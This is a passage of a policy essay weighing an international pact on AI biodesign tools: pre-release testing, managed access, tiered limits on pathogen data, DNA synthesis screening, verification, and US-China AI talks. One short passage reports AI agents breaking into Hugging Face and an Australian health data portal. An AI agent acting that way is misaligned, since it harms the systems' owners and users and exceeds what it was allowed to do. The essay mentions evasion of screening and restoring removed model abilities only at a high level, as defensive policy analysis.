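James Lewis, writing for CEPA, doubts that anyone can yet draw such lines, because he thinks AI is not understood well enough for thresholds that would last. His model of a good threshold comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which states have restricted exports of missiles and missile technology since 1987. Its strictest controls apply to missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Lewis also thinks people call for blanket bans because that is easier than specifying the risk.

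Training compute is only loosely related to what a biodesign tool can do, whereas a missile's range and payload are physical properties that directly affect what it can do. The relationship between compute and capability also changes as developers learn to get more from less computing.

Thresholds also affect some countries more than others. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A compute threshold would be open to the same tactic. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 biological models trained with the most computing power had at least one American author.

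However, the missile regime is more flexible than Lewis's comparison suggests. It is an informal arrangement without a treaty, and its members revise the technical annex as technology changes. A pact on biodesign tools could work the same way, with a main text that commits states to control tools that substantially help someone make a pandemic pathogen, and an annex of current numbers and tests that experts would revise. Governments would have to sign without knowing exactly what the annex will require in five years, and some would refuse. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues want regulators to have "sufficient, although not unlimited" freedom to change the definition, and a pact would need a similar limit.

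Lewis's argument is therefore a strong objection to a treaty with a fixed number in it, but a much weaker objection to a pact in general, because several of the duties a pact could impose do not depend on measuring an AI model.

### Testing before release

In 2024 an international group of developers adopted *Responsible AI x Biodesign*, a voluntary statement committing them to develop ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities, run these evaluations before release, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues welcome the statement, and two of them signed it as supporters. But they don't think it is enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, few model developers know much about biosecurity, and there is no standard test for dangerous capabilities.

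A pact could require each government to give an agency the power to have a narrow class of biodesign models independently tested before release. If the results were bad, the agency could impose safety measures. The requirement would apply to both companies and university groups, whoever funded the work.

The testers cannot make a dangerous pathogen to see whether a design works, but they can use harmless stand-ins, for instance by checking whether an AI-run robot can make a benign pathogen without human help. They would set a threshold beforehand, such as the percentage of steps that the AI has automated. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues would presume that a model should be open, so the agency would need a reason to restrict it.

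For researchers, the main drawback is delay. A university group that waits two months for a test may see a rival publish first, so the agency would need enough money and staff to work fast.

Open weights raise a more serious objection, because the model that people use next year may not be the one that passed the test. Within weeks of the first Evo model's release, other scientists had trained it further on a kind of data that its developers had deliberately left out, in this case from a benign family of viruses. Testers can partly address this by training the model further themselves and testing the modified version too, but that makes each test more expensive, and no agency could try every modification.

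### Managed access

Under managed access, a user's permissions could depend on the tool as well as the person. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework, published by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello through NTI in January 2026, that ties the level of access to the tool's risk.

A low-risk tool would stay free to download. For a riskier one, users might have to register, prove that they work at a recognised institution, and describe their project. For the riskiest tools, the developer could keep the weights on its own server, where users would send requests and get designs back. The developer could then log requests, limit how many each user makes, and close accounts.

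Requiring managed access would change the field's habits a great deal, since very few developers now keep their models behind an interface. A university group can upload its weights once and do no further work. Under managed access, it would have to run a server and check identities for as long as people use the tool. Most groups have neither the money nor the staff, so a national laboratory or a shared international host would probably have to do it for them.

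Controlling access to the tools would delay users. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already controls access to human genetic data through committees, and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues report that a decision can take months, that some scientists find the decisions arbitrary, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. They propose guaranteeing applicants a fast decision and a neutral appeal. Even then, scientists at little-known institutes would have more trouble proving their credentials than less able scientists at well-known universities such as Harvard.

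Restricting access to new biodesign tools could still help, despite the usual objection that it is too late because so many weights are already public. Today's tools will plausibly matter less as better ones appear, but this helps only if access to the better ones stays restricted. One capable developer who openly releases an equivalent model would undo much of the benefit. That risk is a reason to have an international rule, but also a reason to doubt how well it would hold.

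### Safeguards inside the tool

Developers can also build safeguards into the tool. They can leave hazardous data out of training, as the Evo and ESM3 teams did, or have a hosted tool check each design before the user sees it. Leaving data out is a small burden for developers, but it makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers who study human viruses.

Users with a model's weights can undo such safeguards, but restoring a missing ability takes further training, which needs data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues therefore propose making the most hazardous data hard to get. Developers could then release their models openly with less concern, and controls on a small amount of data could replace controls on a large number of models.

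### Five levels for biological data

The main proposal for such controls is Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, which appeared in *Science*. It sorts data about pathogens into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", or BDLs, by how much the data could contribute to a dangerous AI model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by an overlapping team, defines the levels and matches each with controls:

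| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not named below, which is the vast majority of biology | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the ability to jump between species | Users with an accredited identity |
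| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread or resist treatment | Users with approval for the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Users who have passed screening in advance |

The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are separate, so BDL-3 data need not come from a level 3 laboratory.

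For the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to run on a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before anything left. A model trained on highly hazardous data would stay inside, because its weights could contain what it had learned. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. But Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the existing examples involves training large AI models, which would need much more computing power and probably a partnership with a big cloud company.

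In the United States, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the Board. A local or regional committee would then review the classification by a fixed deadline, and the Board would handle the most worrying cases itself. Scientists could appeal. The rules would apply to companies as well as government grantees, but only to newly created data, so data already in public databases would stay there.

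Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want clear and objective rules, and they criticise American research policies that have scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". But their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all use the same phrase. They leave it to the Board to make the definitions more exact by naming virus families and amounts of data. Making them exact is most of the hard work, and an international pact would need many governments to agree on the result.

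The levels also rest on the assumption, which may be wrong, that a model cannot easily work out from a genome alone how a virus will behave. That is why data on what a virus does ranks above plain sequence data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues note that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If models keep getting better at this, the large amount of BDL-1 data would become more dangerous than its label suggests.

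The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will keep learning from large datasets. Whoever controls the data therefore has influence over the tools, but broad controls would hold back useful tools along with harmful ones. The best defence of the BDL proposal is that it is narrow. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasted the proposal with the Trump administration's Genesis Mission, a plan to train AI on huge scientific datasets, and most of that data would presumably be BDL-0.

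Managed access could even make some data easier to use. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) says that American biological data is scattered among incompatible collections, and proposes a managed access framework partly to fix this.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing it quickly saves lives. But data on a virus that is spreading among people may also be what a malicious user wants. Someone would have to decide within days whether to lift the restrictions, so a pact should name that person or body in advance.

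### Synthesis screening

A DNA supplier that screens its orders compares each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose company screens its orders, describes the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, and a competitor that skips it may get the sale. Gammack therefore wants the law to require all suppliers to screen. His company would benefit from such a law, but he is surely right that suppliers have an incentive to skip screening.

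Screening is a small burden for most researchers, since few orders resemble anything dangerous. The main objection is that it can fail. Researchers have found technical ways around some current systems, sometimes with the help of AI. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds and promotes screening, but even they say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that it may become less robust than they had hoped. They are responding with better software and checks on other suppliers, such as automated laboratories. Nobody in this debate seems to think that imperfect screening is worse than none, so the objection is to relying on screening alone.

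A pact could also borrow targets from Monrad and colleagues. By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while ordinary customers still get DNA cheaply and easily. They also want enough secrecy that an attacker can't tell which suppliers might let an order through, which would be awkward for a pact because states normally want to know exactly who is complying.

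### What the law requires now

No country legally required screening in August 2024, according to Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues. The United States has since gone furthest, but it still has no law covering the whole market.

The American rules began with the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from the White House science office (OSTP), which stemmed from the same executive order as the 10²³ threshold. The framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it in May 2025, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

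NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy requires anyone who receives federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Except for limited offline use, new benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A researcher who violates the policy can lose current funding and be ineligible for funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

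The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A later president can also change it, and NIST's work depends on funding it may not get. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure about NIST's funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will now screen all their customers, including those outside the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening only one tool among many and would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

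Only Congress can cover the rest of the American market. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* adds that NIST would get a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools. The House has its own bill. The company heads behind June's open letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation helped to organise, wanted Congress to act in its current session. But by November, NTI was aiming for early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027.

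In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders, but the European Parliament and the member states have to agree before it becomes law. The British government published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers, but it is not legally binding. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, makes buyers of certain listed equipment and biological agents register so that officials can trace purchases. It does not explicitly require DNA suppliers to screen what they sell. CACDA's joint request with NTI for mandatory screening suggests that the Chinese association saw room for stronger rules.

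A pact may not be the only way to bring these systems together. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American market rules could spread screening without multilateral diplomacy, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply. This should work well for suppliers that export to the United States. A pact would be most useful for those that sell only at home, since the American rules should hardly affect them.

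### Reporting incidents

When a supplier refuses a suspicious order, the customer can try another supplier. The new American policy therefore has screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures. Monrad and colleagues consider this kind of reporting increasingly important for the same reason.

A pact could extend the duty to developers, who would report stolen weights, repeated attempts at misuse, and dangerous abilities discovered only after release. Each government would name an office to receive the reports and pass serious ones to its counterparts abroad. Honest researchers would face little burden apart from false alarms. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues warn that automatic monitoring of users still lacks good baselines for normal behavior, so false alarms could be frequent at first.

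A pact could make it normal to report a weakness to the maker first and the public later, since governments and companies will object that a report can reveal the weakness to the wrong people. Software engineers solved a similar problem this way, and biologists have now done the same. In October 2025 *Science* published a study that found a flaw in DNA screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the screening companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared. A pact would not make rival governments share what their intelligence services know, so the reports would mostly concern criminals and accidents.

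### Something in return

Countries with few biodesign tools of their own would take on duties under a pact and will ask what they get in return. The BWC is a precedent, since its members promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A pact could offer these countries free or subsidised use of hosted tools, places in trusted research environments, or help setting up screening.

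The *Hindustan Times* article suggests a commercial way to fund the constant updates that screening software needs. India could turn this upkeep into an affordable service for its own laboratories and for others across the Global South, much as it did with digital identity and payments. The income would give India a good reason to want everyone to screen.

Sharing is risky because a tool that helps a foreign laboratory design vaccines could also help it design something harmful. Hosted access reduces this risk by giving the laboratory designs but not the model's weights. However, the laboratory then depends on a foreign server that someone could switch off in a crisis, when it would need the tool. Poorer countries would be right to ask for a guarantee of continued access, though richer countries would find it expensive to provide.

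### What could come first

A pact could soon include synthesis screening, incident reporting between named national offices, and subsidised access to tools that everyone considers safe, because none of these requires anyone to settle how dangerous a model is. Screening, for example, applies to an order for DNA, whatever model produced the design. Governments could also agree early to protect new BDL-4 data, because the category is small and few laboratories produce such data. They would still have to write the exact definition, which the proposal leaves to a board.

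A pact cannot yet require developers to withhold models that are too capable, because there is no accepted test for "too capable". Strict managed access also has to wait until experts can reliably identify which tools belong in the top tier. Rules for the lower data levels should wait for experiments that compare models trained with and without particular data.

States could agree now that developers of a narrow class of models must test them before release and give the results to a national agency, without yet agreeing on a pass mark. After a few years, the agencies could set one using comparable results from many models. Until then, a developer could get an alarming result and release the model anyway. A pact could let the agency delay release in such cases, but without a pass mark the agency would have to use its own judgement, and governments would have to trust each other's agencies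 to judge well.

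## Could compliance be checked?

A government that limits its own developers will want a way to check whether other countries are limiting theirs, which diplomats call "verification". Under a pact on biodesign tools, outsiders could learn a good deal about what developers publish and what DNA suppliers sell, but much less about what happens on developers' own computers. They would probably learn nothing about a secret state programme until someone revealed it.

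### What an outsider could see

The duties in this table run from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Duty | What an outsider could observe | What would stay hidden | How easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a screening law and name a contact office | The text of the law, and whether the office answers | How strictly officials enforce the law | Easy |
| Test a model before releasing its weights | The published model and the test report | Copies that the developer shared privately | Easy, but only after release |
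| Screen DNA orders and customers | Screening records, certificates and the response to test orders | Unregistered suppliers, and DNA that laboratories make themselves | Fairly easy for a national regulator |
| Test a model that stays on the developer's server | The test report, and repeat tests if the developer allows them | Later changes to the model | Moderate |
| Give access only to vetted users | Logs, and the response to test applications | Misuse by insiders, stolen weights, altered logs | Moderate |
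| Leave hazardous data out of training | Poor results on related tasks, and training records if the developer shares them | Unrecorded data, and later retraining by others | Hard |
| Report incidents | The reports that arrive | Incidents that nobody reports | Hard |
| Declare training runs | Very large runs, from their chips and electricity use | Runs on a few chips | Hard for most biodesign tools |
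| Keep biodesign tools out of secret weapons work | Usually nothing, unless an insider talks or a spy finds out | Nearly everything | Hardly possible |

The release of weights is easy to check because it is public. If a covered model appears online without a test report, anyone can see the violation, download the model and run the tests. But nobody can recall the weights by then, so the pact would need a penalty that deters such releases.

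A developer that keeps its model on a server could test one version and offer users another. An auditor could catch this by comparing the hash of the tested model with the hash of the model in use. A hash is a short code computed from the file of weights, and it changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The auditor would have to compute the second hash on the server itself, so the developer would have to give the auditor access.

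Confirming that a developer left hazardous data out of training is harder. A model's poor results on related tasks suggest that the data was left out but don't prove it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an emerging way to audit whether a hazardous ability is gone. The paper also reports that researchers partly restored such an ability in Evo 2 by training it further, so an audit of the original model provides little evidence about modified copies.

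DNA screening is probably the best candidate for serious checks. A regulator can place test orders and see whether the supplier stops them, so the check doesn't depend on the supplier's paperwork. Monrad and colleagues want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are weak. National regulators could protect that information by telling other governments only what share of suppliers passed. The other governments would then have to trust the regulator or agree on an outside body to place the test orders.

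Incident reports are hard to interpret. A country that reports nothing may have had no incidents, or it may have missed or hidden them. The country with the most reports may just have the best detection.

### Why counting chips would miss most biodesign tools

Proposals for verifying limits on the largest AI models usually start with hardware. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could keep a register of who buys them. Training one of these models also takes tens of thousands of chips running for months, in buildings that use a lot of electricity and that satellites can photograph. Inspectors could visit the data centre, count the chips and ask what each group of chips has been used for.

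A rough calculation shows why this works badly for biodesign tools. During training, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, manages very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

chip-days = training operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in President Biden's former executive order, takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That means running 29,000 chips for 100 days, which would be hard to hide. The 7-billion-parameter biological model from the earlier example takes about 11,000 chip-days, or 100 chips for under four months. The 1-billion-parameter model takes about 174 chip-days, so one server with eight chips could train it in about three weeks, drawing about as much power as a few kitchen ovens.

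To find that run, inspectors would need to know about every such server in every university and company, and most of these servers do unrelated work. A cloud company could check who rents its chips, but a three-week job on eight of them would look like thousands of others. Adapting an existing model takes even less computing.

Copies are even harder to trace. The weights of a model with 1 billion parameters take up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), which reports on a meeting of 38 experts from 32 countries, adds that developers can keep AI systems and their data in the cloud, without a physical location of their own. An inspector may therefore have no site to visit. Inspectors also could not save time by checking only the tools that developers keep private. Chan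 and colleagues cite an analysis that found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it is to obtain.

Hardware checks could still help verify compliance with part of a pact. Language models that operate biodesign tools as agents do need huge training runs, at least at the frontier, and a few future biological foundation models might too. For other models, a duty to declare training runs would depend almost entirely on developers' honesty.

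### The same equipment for vaccines and weapons

Biology was difficult to inspect long before AI. The BWC's ban rests on the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this criterion prohibits everything relevant to the treaty unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. An inspector who finds a tank of dangerous bacteria therefore has to work out what its owners intend to do with it, because it could belong to a vaccine project.

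Nuclear sites are easier to inspect than biology laboratories, because enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and inspectors can weigh the material. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory can keep a tiny sample and grow a large stock later. Much of the equipment is also ordinary. James Lewis writes in his CEPA article that restrictions on breweries were considered during early efforts at biological arms control, since brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

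Checks from a distance can go badly wrong. Lewis cites a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998 based on satellite images and soil samples, which were weak evidence for a missile strike. He describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the American allegation concerned an ingredient of nerve gas. Distant checks can also miss a real weapons programme. The Soviet Union joined the BWC and then ran an enormous secret programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from scientists who defected, beginning in 1989.

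States also disagree about what counts as a biological weapon. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. According to *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, BWC members then argued over whether the treaty covers insects, and Denmark and the Netherlands said it does not. In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council it had evidence of American-backed weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other states called this disinformation, and the treaty had no inspectors to settle the matter.

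Evidence of purpose is even weaker for a biodesign tool, because an inspector can rarely tell from a design file what its owner wants it for. The experts at the InterAcademy Partnership meeting stressed that turning the file into biological material still takes a laboratory. An inspector looking for evidence of a weapon would therefore do better to visit laboratories than to search computers.

### Rating laboratories without proving intent

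In a paper NTI published in November 2025, Bijl and colleagues propose rating how a laboratory behaves rather than trying to prove what it intends. They call their approach INTENT, for "indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence, and transparency".

Assessors would begin by gathering evidence about a research or production facility from public data and visits. BWC members would decide together which sites to visit and when, so that no single country could pick the targets. The assessors would then score the facility from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on each indicator:

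- *Technical risk* is about dangerous agents. Assessors would ask whether the facility has a good reason to hold them and can contain them safely.
- *Executive oversight* is about management, including whether there is a biosafety committee, proper training and supervision by senior scientists.
- *Negligence* covers missing paperwork and precautions, such as safety plans, checks on staff and assessments of whether research could be misused.
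- *Transparency* concerns openness. A facility would score badly if it refused audits or peer review, hid its protocols or described its aims vaguely.

The average of the four scores would determine the facility's tier. Tier 1 facilities follow international norms. Tier 2 facilities are probably peaceful but have uneven safety practices. Tier 3 facilities clearly violate safety norms or do unexplained work that poses a credible risk. For Tier 4 facilities, strong circumstantial evidence suggests deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could be grounds for a formal investigation.

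Averaging is a weakness because good scores can offset a terrible one. Suppose a laboratory holds a dangerous agent for no good reason and scores 4 for technical risk, but has excellent management, paperwork and public relations and scores 1 in the other three categories. Its average is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.75, which is closest to Tier 2. A competent secret programme might get similar scores. It would be better if a 4 for technical risk triggered a review by itself.

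An honest laboratory could be rated poorly because it can't afford committees, training and record-keeping. Bijl and colleagues recognise this problem and want to tie the ratings to help for poorer countries. They also expect companies to fear that auditors will steal their secrets, and states to disagree about what counts as negligence or sufficient oversight. The Biological Weapons Convention currently has no trained auditors, data systems or evaluation procedures for producing such ratings.

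The paper argues that a graded rating is less provocative than a verdict of guilty or innocent, because even Tier 4 does not directly accuse a country of making weapons. That seems optimistic, since a government whose laboratory is placed in a tier defined partly by evidence of "deliberate misuse" will probably take the rating as an accusation. Including negligence makes the ratings more useful for preventing accidents but, as the paper concedes, it also makes a careless laboratory harder to distinguish from a hostile one.

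INTENT rates laboratories and plants, so a pact could not simply apply it to AI models. But three of its indicators would suit a team that develops biodesign tools. Assessors could ask who oversees the team, whether it considered misuse before training a model, and whether it publishes its safety tests. To rate technical risk, they would need a standard test of what the model can do, which does not exist yet.

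### The American proposal for an AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the announcement unexpected. The United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification since.

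The proposal soon became broader and vaguer. On 22 October the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee about "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcing, verifying and implementing the treaty. When BWC members met in Geneva that December, the American delegation submitted no working paper on the idea and instead held a lunchtime event on the 15th. The official flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

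The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by someone who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, gives the fullest account of the event. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that AI could flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early, trace its source, improve DNA screening and help governments fill in the declarations that BWC members exchange to build confidence. He also said that AI might eventually support verification, but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how AI could be prepared for verification and how anyone would know that it worked, the speakers avoided the question. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) is more positive, noting that many points were unresolved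 but that DiNanno's attendance showed high-level interest.

There has been little sign of progress since then. At the February 2026 session of the BWC's working group, the United States tried to limit future talks on verification to two articles of the treaty, the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. In August it raised questions about the term "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The daily reports from the two sessions mention no American AI system, though delegates did much of the August work in closed meetings.

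The Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could analyse verification data faster and on a larger scale than human analysts can. That would help with the declarations, which arrive in several languages and which few people have time to compare with published research. But the system would have to raise very few false alarms. Suppose it monitors 10,000 laboratories, five of which are violating the treaty. If it catches all five and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, it raises about 100 false alarms, and roughly one flagged laboratory in 21 is a violator. Someone would have to visit every flagged laboratory, and the BWC has no inspectors.

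A secret programme would also keep its work out of the declarations and journals that the system analyses. A government whose laboratory was flagged would want to know why. The InterAcademy Partnership meeting considered AI a possible way to raise confidence in compliance, but warned that its results are hard to explain and validate. AI therefore seems more useful for choosing what to ask a government than for deciding whether it has complied.

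The pact's drafters cannot count on the BWC to solve the problem of verification soon. By the end of August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed more than 90% of a report on strengthening the treaty, and their last session is due on 7–11 December. Even if they finish, the report's section on verification would only set up another working group, after a review conference in 2027, to develop possible measures.

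### Is an unverified agreement worth having?

Lewis sees the difficulty of verification as another reason to think that international AI agreements could not yet improve security. The worry is that honest states would accept the burdens of an agreement while dishonest ones carried on in secret. An unverified promise could even make things worse if it led governments to relax and spend less on vaccines or intelligence. Some BWC members maintain that a verification system must be legally binding to be effective. Others at the CBW Events session in February replied that voluntary measures could supplement a binding core.

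People who would accept an unverified pact can point to the BWC, which has never had a verification system. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. But Lewis notes that biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, so states might have avoided them anyway. The treaty also did not stop the Soviet Union, a large state that was determined to cheat. Still, the norm plausibly influenced many smaller states that never started a programme.

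Part of this dispute disappears once one asks who might cheat. Someone who cares only about the consequences has a reason to cheat when:

gain from cheating > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

A university group that skips a required safety test gains perhaps a few weeks' lead over a rival. It will almost certainly be caught, because it wants to publish its model, and if funders and journals insist on the test, the penalty is also heavy. Peer review and transparency should therefore work well on most developers, without international inspectors. Shared norms also help, since many scientists would be embarrassed to release a dangerous model even if nobody punished them. A state that wants a secret weapon may see a large gain and a small chance of getting caught, and embarrassment is unlikely to stop it.

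It also matters whether a duty is useful when only most people comply. Testing is, because if 80% of developers test their models, they will find problems in those models whatever the other 20% do. So are publishing test results and reporting incidents. The case for norms and transparency applies best to these duties.

Managed access is much more fragile, because one developer can defeat it by putting an equivalent tool online. Everyone would know who had done it, but that would not undo the release. The sceptics are right that good behaviour by most developers is not enough, and a pact would need governments that can stop a release in advance. Screening is in between. An attacker will look for a supplier that does not screen, but each supplier that does makes the search longer and riskier. Suppliers can save money by skipping screening, so they need real inspections, which national regulators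 can carry out.

Strict verification is a reasonable demand for promises states make about their own conduct, above all a promise not to use biodesign tools for weapons. The BWC already prohibits that use, so a pact that repeated the ban without a way to check compliance would add very little. A pact limited to companies, universities and DNA suppliers could do without inspections of military laboratories, but its drafters should state openly in the text that it offers no assurance about secret state programmes.

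## Would the governments that matter agree?

Even a pact that exempts military laboratories needs governments to sign it and pass laws. As of late November 2026, the United States and China are talking about the risks of AI, but neither has publicly offered to negotiate limits on biodesign tools. James Lewis argues in his CEPA article that an agreement is premature. He probably wrote it in September 2025, since he dates the first AI-designed viruses to "earlier this month" and King and colleagues posted their phage preprint that month. Some of his premises are now out of date, while later events have supported others.

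### Lewis's premises, 14 months later

Lewis thinks an agreement requires governments to see the same threat, to want to deal with it together, and to keep the number of participants small. His model is the Cold War. He argues that arms control followed the Cuban Missile Crisis because leaders in Washington and Moscow remembered the Second World War and feared another one fought with nuclear weapons.

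AI has had no crisis on that scale, but in July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives both incidents as examples of the danger that the US and China now want to warn each other about. Both were computer intrusions, though, and a government can worry a great deal about rogue agents without considering AI tools that design proteins.

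Lewis also fears biological weapons less than many others do. He considers them easy to make but hard to use, and writes that nobody has used one "other than in a salad bar and a subway car". This understates the record. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The best-known subway attack, in Tokyo in 1995, used a nerve gas, not a biological weapon. The danger of infecting their own side may deter most states, but it might not deter a small group willing to accept that risk.

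Lewis judged that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. He found Russia's thinking unclear, and thought China believed it could manage the risks without pausing development. He described the Trump administration as more interested in trade and business than in arms control.

His remaining premise is that every additional participant makes a deal harder, so he would not start at the United Nations. But he thinks a deal without China would be worth little, and he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to take part. He warns that China might join talks mainly to slow American progress.

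Lewis could imagine the American, Chinese and Russian presidents making a political commitment not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, but he thought it unlikely. Otherwise he favored amending existing non-proliferation agreements, and he suspected that the world might never need a separate agreement for AI.

### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

Lewis's premise about China has aged the worst. The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) valued the talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. An official who opposes any agreement could still support talks for that reason.

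China and the United States held their first session on AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the work for the American side. Lewis was therefore right about the administration's priorities, but the trade talks helped get AI onto the agenda.

After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording".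 The two governments' willingness to announce one arrangement under two names is encouraging for anyone drafting a text for both, although the agreed wording does not mention biology.

The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thinks each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

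A channel with that threshold would miss most biodesign incidents. Stealing a model's weights causes no immediate physical harm, and a tool that proves more dangerous than its developer thought may cause none for years. To use the channel for biology, drafters would have to add a category for dangerous capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone. They would also need reports from universities, which Triolo's scheme leaves out.

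The next exchange between the United States and China was due in November. Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A shared method would have been useful for a pact.

The reported result was narrower. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding builds on a November 2024 statement by Xi and President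 Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange on testing.

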